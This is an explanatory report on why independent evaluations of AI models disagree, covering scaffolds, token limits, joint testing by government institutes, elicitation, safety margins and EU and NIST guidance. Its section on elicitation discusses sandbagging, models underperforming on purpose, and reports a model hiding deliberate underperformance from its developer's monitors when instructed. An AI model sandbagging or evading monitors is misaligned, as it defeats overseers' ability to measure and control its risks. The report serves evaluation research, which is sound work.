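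gian-cool's *Opus 4.6 vs GPT Codex 5.3 vs GPT 5.4*, a comparison of slightly earlier results, notes that OpenAI had used Codex on this benchmark while Anthropic and Google had used Terminus-2. If they did the same for these launches, Vals AI's scaffold matched Anthropic's and not OpenAI's. Nobody seems to have isolated the cause, though, and memory limits alone can change a score on this benchmark by 6 points, as Anthropic found.

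Different scaffolds can produce similar scores. In the same comparison, Anthropic reported 64.7% for GPT-5.2-Codex and OpenAI reported 64.0%. Two differences in set-up may have cancelled each other out, or this model may have worked well with either scaffold.

For version 2.1 of the benchmark, R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) sets OpenAI's figures for Claude models beside results from Anthropic's tests with mini-swe-agent. Anthropic's figures are higher for all three models:

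- Claude Mythos 5: 88.0%, against 84.3% from OpenAI
- Claude Opus 4.8: 82.7%, against 78.9%
- Claude Fable 5: 84.3%, against 83.4%

OpenAI reported 88.8% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol. That is 4.5 points above OpenAI's figure for Mythos 5, but less than 1 point above Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5. The chart does not show what caused the differences.

Two published scores for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 are close. Vellum, a software company, reports 57.7% in a table that appears to come from OpenAI. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own benchmarks, measured 56%. The corresponding scores for GPT-5.6 Sol are 37.3% and 37%. Artificial Analysis ran Astra in Codex, so it probably used much the same scaffold as OpenAI.

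A reader could mistake a different model's score for a conflicting result on the same model. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 64.1% for "GPT-6.2 Astra", a later model with nearly the same name.

### An official evaluation of DeepSeek V4

Governments and developers can also disagree about how capable a model is overall. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 scored better in DeepSeek's own evaluations than in CAISI's. In DeepSeek's data, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

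CAISI combined results from many benchmarks into a single scale, on which 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) gives ratings of 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 999 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 would therefore solve about three quarters of the time a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

Poor hosting is a less likely explanation than usual, because CAISI ran the model on rented processors with the settings DeepSeek recommends. Doolpa attributes the difference to DeepSeek favouring benchmarks where the gap was small. If so, the two organisations disagree about which tests to count, and they could still have got the same score on any one of them. A reader would have to compare their results benchmark by benchmark to find out. Each organisation also has a stake in the answer, since DeepSeek is promoting its model and CAISI is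 comparing a Chinese model with American ones.

Official testers sometimes agree with developers. Z.ai, another Chinese company, called its GLM-5.2 the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though less capable than the leading American models.

### Llama 3.1 in three countries

Government institutes have also tested the same model together to find out why their results differ. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first such exercise, which ran in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta.

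One test was GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. All three institutes gave the model eight solved examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Their scores still differed by more than 5 points.

The institutes then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how the software found the answer in each reply and how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. The American score was 96.4% and the British one 94.8%.

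The model had not improved at arithmetic, so the first Singaporean figure had understated its ability by about 6 points. The remaining gap between the American and British scores is about twice its standard error, so it may or may not be due to chance. The American and Singaporean scores, which came from the same eight examples, are 0.2 points apart. Different examples could explain the lower British score, but the institutes did not report testing this.

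The teams deliberately chose different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. They scored the replies with F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Institute | Solved examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| United States | 0 | Yes | Detailed, tuned to this test | 82.7 |

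The American team, which had spent extra time improving its prompt, scored 9.4 points higher than the British team. It changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so the result shows the value of the whole effort but not of each change separately. The effect would probably be smaller for a reasoning model.

The institutes discussed reporting a range of scores from different prompts, which would have described the model better than any of the three figures. They also suggested that teams register their methods before testing to find such differences early.

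### Cyber tests from a shared baseline

In the network's third exercise, in 2025, the UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and Intercode (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). All three started with the same tools, a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then changed one setting at a time, so the exercise was designed to measure the effect of settings, not whether the institutes agreed.

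Most settings had little effect. Changing the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools did not significantly change the success rate. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect of the factors tested. One model, labelled Model E, succeeded in about two thirds of its Intercode attempts and a tenth of its Cybench attempts.

The institutes' test of tools was mild. They removed the Python tool but left Python itself on the computer, and the models learned to start it from the command line. On Intercode, the models used many times more tokens this way, so a low token limit could cause them to fail.

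Temperature affected one of the two models, but the published accounts disagree about which. Seah and colleagues report that higher temperatures hurt Model E and not Model F. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, reports the reverse. The summary is probably wrong, because the longer report by Seah and colleagues includes the statistical analysis and explains that Model F may have been unaffected because its other sampling settings excluded unlikely tokens.

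The summary also reports that the models ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but UK AISI thinks the faults may have lowered the success rates.

### Singapore and Korea build separate tests

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea have since asked directly whether independent teams would reach the same findings. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes their joint study. They tested how well agents do office and customer-service work, which is a question of capability, and whether the agents reveal private information along the way, which is mostly a question of behaviour.

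In one task, an agent has to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of their last meeting. The notes from that meeting include a reminder to consider suing the other company, and the agent must send this reminder only to its own side. A language model checks the record against a list of yes-or-no criteria. One correctness criterion is that the meeting has the right date and time, and one safety criterion is that the other company did not receive the internal notes.

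The institutes shared 12 tasks, six designed by each, along with three models, the criteria and the judge. Both used a ReAct-style scaffold and ran every model ten times on every task. They built everything else separately:

- Singapore used its own testing software, while Korea built on Inspect, a public framework from the UK AISI.
- A language model played the user in both. In Singapore it took turns with the agent in a conversation, while in Korea the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything.
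- Singapore's tools were imitations or ran locally, while some of Korea's connected to live services.
- Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages. One step can produce several messages, so these limits are not equivalent.

The table shows the percentage of runs that met every correctness criterion, and the percentage that met every correctness and safety criterion.

| Tasks designed by | Model | Fully correct, Singapore's test | Fully correct, Korea's test | Fully correct and safe, Singapore's test | Fully correct and safe, Korea's test |
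|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 71.4% | 70.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 74.5% | 66.7% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 65.4% | 50.0% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that the differences show how hard it is to reproduce results with independently built software. However, in five of the six rows, the percentages of runs that were both correct and safe agree to within 5 points.

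The teams disagreed about correctness partly because they treated unfinished runs differently. On Korea's tasks, 17 of Singapore's 180 runs reached the step limit, and Singapore left them out of its percentages, while Korea left out none. If Singapore had counted those runs as failures, the results on Korea's tasks would have been as follows, out of 60 runs per model.

| Model | Fully correct, Singapore's test | Fully correct, Korea's test | Fully correct and safe, Singapore's test | Fully correct and safe, Korea's test |
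|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 42 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 41 | 40 | 20 | 19 |
| C | 34 | 30 | 10 | 11 |

The largest gap in correctness on these tasks, for Model C, falls from 15 points to 7. The numbers of runs that were both correct and safe become almost identical. Some of the excluded runs might have succeeded with a higher limit, so counting them all as failures could understate what a model can do, but leaving them out overstates the performance of a model that gets stuck.

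On Singapore's tasks, Model B was fully correct in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore and 21 of 60 in Korea. Unfinished runs cannot explain this gap, because none of these runs reached the limit. If the two set-ups were equally hard for Model B, a gap this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time in a single comparison, and perhaps 6% of the time in at least one of six comparisons.

Three of Singapore's six tasks involve helping a customer, so how the agent talks to the user might matter. In Korea, an agent that did not call the tool would never have learned what the customer wanted. The institutes did not test this or any other difference on its own, so the cause remains unknown.

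The judge is a less likely cause. People checked a sample of its decisions and agreed with 99.3% of them in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. Agreement was much lower in the network's third exercise, where the judges' decisions differed from people's on 23–28% of agents' attempts at tasks involving fraud or private information. The Singapore–Korea study used narrower criteria written for each task, which probably helped, though it also used different models and tasks.

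The two institutes would have named different models as the most capable. In Singapore's test, Model B was fully correct most often on both institutes' tasks. In Korea's test, Model C came first on Singapore's tasks and Model A on Korea's, though by small margins. Both institutes found that Model B was the most careful with private information on both sets of tasks. On Singapore's tasks, it met every safety criterion in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of Korea's, while neither of the other models reached 57% in either test. This large difference appeared under both set-ups, unlike the smaller differences in correctness.

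### Causes that recur

Differences in scaffolds are the most common explanation for gaps between developers' and independent testers' scores on agent benchmarks. CAIS supported this explanation by changing the scaffold, which closed most of the gap. For GPT-5.1 on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the explanation is still a guess, though a reasonable one.

Limits on tokens or steps come up repeatedly, usually together with a decision about scoring. In the 2024 pilot, token limits and answer extraction lowered Singapore's GSM8K score. In the Singapore–Korea study, the step limit mattered because only one institute had runs to exclude. Teams that share their logs can find such causes with fairly little work, since they may only have to rescore old runs. Finding the effect of a scaffold or a simulated user requires new runs.

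Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* argues that many choices that seem unimportant on their own add up to a substantial gap between an independent score and the developer's. Evaluators often do not report their prompt or temperature, and Epoch AI points out elsewhere that this makes it hard to find the source of a discrepancy.

Published comparisons are too few to show how often teams disagree, and they are not a random sample. Independent testers concentrate on prominent models and popular benchmarks, and surprising gaps attract more attention than matches. But a team that gets an implausible score may find and fix the fault before publishing, as Singapore's institute did with GSM8K, and most teams would then have no reason to report the first score. Institutes in a shared exercise have also agreed to compare methods, so their results may be closer than those of teams that don't communicate.

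## What a single result can and cannot support

Often only one team has published a score, so a reader has nothing to compare it with. A genuine success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, however crude the scaffold or small the budget, but a failure could be due to the model or to almost any part of the protocol.

As before, $F$ is the model's true average score under one legitimate protocol and $C(m)$ is its best score with any legitimate prompt, scaffold and budget, so $F$ is a lower bound on $C(m)$. An upper bound needs a further premise, that better elicitation would add no more than some amount $\delta$:

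$$F \le C(m) \le F + \delta$$

Ignoring chance variation, the test measures $F$, the performance the evaluator obtained, but the evaluator has to argue for a value of $\delta$, the most that further work would add. If a model scores 30% and there is good reason to think that more work would add at most 15 points, its best performance is between 30% and 45%. Without an argument about $\delta$, the upper limit is 100%.

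### Successes that do not count

A success is invalid if the model had seen the answer, exploited a loophole in the grader, passed a test that checks too little, or relied on a scaffold or prompt that did the hard part for it. It can also be a lucky guess. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, so a pass@10 score on multiple-choice questions is almost no evidence of capability.

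Warning signs in METR's elicitation guidelines include an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of the same task, and an occasional success on a very hard task. Either could be luck, but the erratic scores could also come from ambiguous instructions or a crashing environment, and a capable agent may find the right idea on only some runs. The evaluator has to read the transcripts to find the cause.

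An invalid success does not show that the model lacks the ability either, so the question stays open until somebody runs a clean test.

Even a valid success shows only that the model can do the task, not that it usually will. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that nobody should present a single run as proof of reliable capability. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which researchers ran each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, measured by consistency, robustness and how well agents predicted their own failures, improved only marginally. An agent with a 70% chance of success on each attempt can do a task, but it would succeed three times in a row only about a third of the time.

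### When elicitation can set an upper limit

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines what would justify an upper bound on the harm a model could do in a particular deployment. An evaluator picks a measure of harm, such as the number of hidden weaknesses a model inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluator then builds a test task that resembles the harmful one, elicits the best performance possible on it, and extrapolates to the real deployment.

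The bound fails if people outside get more out of the model than the evaluators did. To judge this risk, Redwood Research compares the evaluators' labour and skill with those of the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more labour and skill than the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, but it does not outmatch the whole community of open-source developers, who keep publishing better methods. A developer can repeat the test as methods improve, provided the model stays on its own servers. If it has released the model for anyone to download, a later test may reveal a danger when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

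The bound also fails if something in the test that is absent in real use holds the model back. Evaluators guard against this mainly by prompting or fine-tuning the model, but each method relies on assumptions that may be false.

#### Prompting

The simpler method is to prompt a helpful-only version of the model. To defend the result, an evaluator lists the reasons a model might underperform and argues that training it to be helpful has removed most of them. For example, if that training included a few dangerous tasks, it would probably reveal and correct any reluctance to do harm.

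This argument is weak against a model that underperforms only on the few tests that matter most, because ordinary training would seldom correct it. The evaluator needs separate evidence that this kind of sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood Research suggests checking whether the model can think of sandbagging strategies at all, whether its scores follow the trend from earlier models, and whether it fails easy tasks while solving harder ones. A model could make its results look less odd by holding back on more tasks, but that would give training more chances to correct it. These checks require some idea of normal performance, though, and nobody knows how good a model should be at, say, manipulating its own internal activity to fool a monitor.

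When Redwood Research wrote its essay, before GPT-6 Astra, it thought models were not capable of targeted sandbagging, so prompting was enough to elicit their capabilities. Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to. This does not show that Astra sandbags without being instructed to, but evaluators can no longer assume that the best models cannot sandbag.

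#### Fine-tuning

Training the model on the dangerous skill itself should remove underperformance if the model also underperforms on the training tasks, if the training penalises it for doing so, and if the penalty works. Redwood Research describes how each condition can fail:

- **Too few tasks.** Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. A model that holds back only on colluding with other models, which happens to be one of the test tasks, never gets corrected. Splitting the tasks at random offers little protection with so few.
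- **Poor examples or grading.** Training on human solutions cannot bring out an ability that exceeds what the humans demonstrate. The best approach for a model may also be one that people would not use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to imitate the experts might do worse.
- **Ineffective training.** There may not be enough examples, or the model may underperform so rarely that correcting it barely improves the training score. With reinforcement learning, it may avoid ever trying the approach that would earn a reward. Redwood Research thinks people could often counter this by suggesting approaches and checking that the model tries them.

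Experiments with password-locked models can show whether a method recovers an ability that researchers already knew about, but not whether a model has other abilities that no known method brings out.

### How much doubt is reasonable

A negative result is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability when there is a specific reason to think a better prompt or scaffold would have helped. For example, the agent may have had no web browser on a task that needed one, its score may still have been rising when it ran out of tokens, or many of its failures may have looked easy to fix. The mere possibility of a better prompt or scaffold is not enough to dismiss the result, because that possibility always exists and no test could then show that a model lacked an ability.

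When evaluators have dealt with problems like these and a second team using known techniques has got little more out of the model, it is reasonable to conclude that the model cannot do the task with current methods. Someone may later prove that conclusion wrong, as with most empirical claims. Redwood Research also accepts that companies can use simplified arguments for now, as long as they state the simplifications and have good reasons for them.

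Evaluators can partly address the remaining doubt with a safety margin, treating the model as somewhat more capable than it appeared. Suppose the danger threshold on a test is 50% and a model scores 30%. If past elicitation work on similar tests added up to 15 points, the projected score is 45%, which is below the threshold. If new scaffolds could plausibly add another 10 points before the next evaluation, the projected score rises to 55%, which exceeds it.

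It is hard to choose the size of the margin. METR's improvements to GPT-4 added 8 points, while changing the scaffold added 36 points to Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench. An 8-point margin would have been much too small for Opus, but a 36-point margin would put many harmless models over the threshold. METR wants evaluators to declare that they believe their margin is sufficient, and suggests later comparing the projection with what agents actually achieve. Evaluators could set margins better from a record of such comparisons than by guessing.

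The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter appears in *AI Act Documents*, requires developers that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must account for weak elicitation, improvements after the test, safeguards that fail, and uncertainties such as how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The code does not specify the size of the margin, so two developers with the same test results could reach different decisions.

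A margin based on ordinary elicitation gaps offers little protection against a model that hides an ability, because the gap could then be far larger than any recorded so far. The margin also doesn't help if the tasks measure the wrong skill.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

People use the same kind of score to support quite different claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Common mistake |
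|---|---|---|
| "It can do this" | A valid success, with the conditions stated | Assuming that the model will usually succeed |
| "It cannot do this" | Repeated failures on sound tasks after a serious attempt at elicitation | Treating one weak set-up as the model's limit |
| "It is better than that model" | The same tasks and grading, set-ups that suit both models, and a difference too large to be chance | Comparing scores from different set-ups, or from one that suits only one model |
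| "It is below a danger threshold" | An upper bound, including a margin, that lies below the threshold on tasks closely related to the danger | Comparing the measured score directly with the threshold |

Showing that a model cannot do a task takes more attempts than people may expect. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, but an attacker who could make 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Even a model with a 26% success rate would fail all ten attempts in about one test out of 20. These figures account only for chance, and weak elicitation adds further doubt.

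A comparison between models may hold only for the set-up used to make it. Suppose Model A scores 60% and Model B scores 50% with the same simple scaffold. Both scores are lower bounds on what the models can do. A better scaffold might raise A to 62% and B to 70%. The evaluator can still say that A is better with the simple scaffold, but to claim that A's best performance is higher, it needs evidence that B cannot get past 60%. McFadyen and colleagues point out that testing every model the same way makes results comparable but does not guarantee that the test shows everything the models can do.

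It takes less evidence to show that a model exceeds a capability threshold than to show that it is below one. If a model exceeds the threshold in a quick test with a basic scaffold, and the successes are valid, better elicitation can only strengthen the conclusion. To show that a model is below the threshold, an evaluator needs all the evidence required to show inability, plus a reason to think that the test tasks track the real danger.

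The Code lets a developer skip some requirements for a new model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one the developer has already judged acceptable. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the older one on light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous skill in question. Poor elicitation of the new model would make this condition easier to meet. The Code tries to prevent that by applying its usual standards to these benchmarks and requiring a wide safety margin for measurement errors.

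### Tracing a disagreement

When two teams get different results, they can look for the cause by changing one factor at a time. Suppose Team A tests a model and gets 35%, while Team B gets 62% with a different scaffold and a larger token budget. Their setups are otherwise the same, so they run the two missing combinations, Team A's scaffold with the larger budget and Team B's scaffold with the smaller one.

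| | Team A's budget | Team B's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's scaffold | 35% | 41% |
| Team B's scaffold | 45% | 62% |

Starting from Team A's set-up, the new scaffold alone adds 10 points and the larger budget alone adds 6. Together they add 27, so 11 points remain:

$$\underbrace{62-35}_{27}=\underbrace{(45-35)}_{10}+\underbrace{(41-35)}_{6}+\underbrace{(62-45-41+35)}_{11}$$

Those 11 points come from the interaction between the scaffold and the budget, so neither explains them alone. For example, Team B's scaffold might summarise long records well, which helps only if the budget is large enough for the records to become long.

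The measured effect of each factor depends on the order of the changes. If Team A adopts the scaffold first, its score rises 10 points, then another 17 when it adopts the budget. If it adopts the budget first, its score rises 6 points, then another 21 with the scaffold. Team A could therefore report that the scaffold is worth 10 points, while Team B, which loses 21 points when it gives up its scaffold, could report 21. Both would be right about their own starting point. A team that tested the two changes only separately would predict a combined score of 51%, leaving 11 points of the disagreement unexplained.

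Interactions are harder to measure than single effects because they are calculated from four noisy scores instead of two. If each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the standard error is 4.2 points for the difference between two scores and 6 points for the interaction. The scaffold's 10-point gain would then be statistically significant ($z \approx 2.4$), but the 11-point interaction would not ($z \approx 1.8$). Using the same tasks in every run and comparing results task by task usually reduces this problem.

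Testing every combination takes four configurations for two factors and 32 for five. Teams can instead start from each team's complete set-up and swap one factor at a time, which takes 12 configurations for five factors. If swapping the grader changes the score by the same amount in both set-ups, the grader probably doesn't interact much with the other factors. If the two amounts differ, as they do for the scaffold in the example, the teams know which factor to test in more combinations.

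Each team should first rerun its own set-up unchanged, confirm which version of the model it tested, and rescore its stored transcripts with the other team's grader. These steps take little work and may resolve the disagreement.

### What official guidance asks for

The Code sets the most demanding requirements for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A developer that signs it must use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and that matches both what relevant attackers could do and the tools and scaffolds the developer expects customers to use. A developer that plans to sell a model inside a coding agent therefore can't rely on a test run without one. Evaluation teams must get suitable access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and enough computing power to repeat runs. They must also have engineering support to find software bugs and refusals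 that artificially lower scores.

The Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and free of methodological flaws. Its examples of how to show the absence of such flaws include rerunning a test under different conditions while varying individual parts of it, much as the two teams do in the example above.

Outsiders may see little of this work. A developer must give the EU's AI Office a detailed description of its evaluations on request, but it only has to publish a summary with high-level results, and only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Readers of the summary may be unable to tell which scaffold or budget was used to get a reassuring result. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with the Code's elicitation requirement. Those disclosures include flexible token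 limits in cyber tests and pass@5 scores in tests of chemical and biological risks.

In the United States, NIST's draft guide of January 2026 is voluntary and covers automated benchmarks. It is for people who run evaluations, but NIST expects it to help readers such as procurement specialists too. The draft says evaluators should qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages. It warns that the statistical analysis may not account for the effects of prompt format or the test environment, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. In a comment on the draft, Princeton University researchers ask for stronger wording on transcripts. Their own transcript analysis found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations by customer service agents, which the final scores would not have revealed.

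The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which builds on NIST's draft, gives more detail on elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves
- about 70–80% of the questions for tuning prompts and settings
- the remaining 20–30% for the final score, which evaluators should not look at until tuning is over

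The guide describes tuning on the questions used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Holding out 20 to 30 percent of the questions for the final score avoids this, but it makes the score less precise on a small benchmark. With 50 questions, only 10 to 15 would be held out, so each would be worth 7 to 10 percentage points. The guide presents the percentages for the split as a rule of thumb and says the number of questions in each set matters more.

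The guide also recommends that evaluators record every setting they tried and discarded, keep full logs along with the exact version of the code, and report any sign that the model recognised it was being tested. Readers could then judge how hard the team had tried, which is the main information missing from most negative results. The guide does not cover how to interpret results, so it sets no standard for how much elicitation is enough to support a claim that a model can't do something.

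### What a second team adds

A second team can repeat the first team's protocol exactly or try to beat the score with its own. An exact repeat tests whether the score came from luck or a mistake in running the evaluation. An independent attempt gives evidence about $\delta$, so it is more useful when the claim is that a model cannot do something.

Access is often the main obstacle. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, about twice as long as METR had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The Code generally requires developers to bring in independent evaluators before release. If developers cannot find a qualified team after a proper search, they must account for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. After release, they must also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards.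 They normally cannot delay publishing the findings by more than 30 business days.

Cost also limits replication. Epoch AI's repeated attempts at 68 unsolved mathematics problems cost more than $220,000, which few independent teams could afford. A second full evaluation is rarely worth the price for a low-stakes product comparison, but it is easier to justify when a negative result would allow the release of a potentially dangerous model, especially if the score is close to the threshold.

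Agreement between teams is weaker evidence if they share tools or assumptions. Suppose each of two teams has a 30% chance of missing an ability. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. If every miss comes from a fault in software that both teams use, both will miss it 30% of the time, and the second team adds nothing. Many teams use the same public benchmarks, graders and evaluation frameworks. The joint exercises between government institutes started from shared tasks or settings, which made differences easier to explain but left all the institutes exposed to some of the same faults.

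Published scores can also make teams less independent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check that early results are broadly consistent with the developer's, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a good way to catch faults in how the model is hosted. But a team that looks for bugs only until its score matches the developer's will tend to confirm that score, even if both scores are too low. The team could reduce this risk by writing down its method beforehand and publishing its first score as well as the corrected one.

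A partial replication can be much cheaper than a full one. A second team can regrade a sample of the first team's transcripts, including successes, and look for failures with an easy fix. It can then rerun only those tasks.
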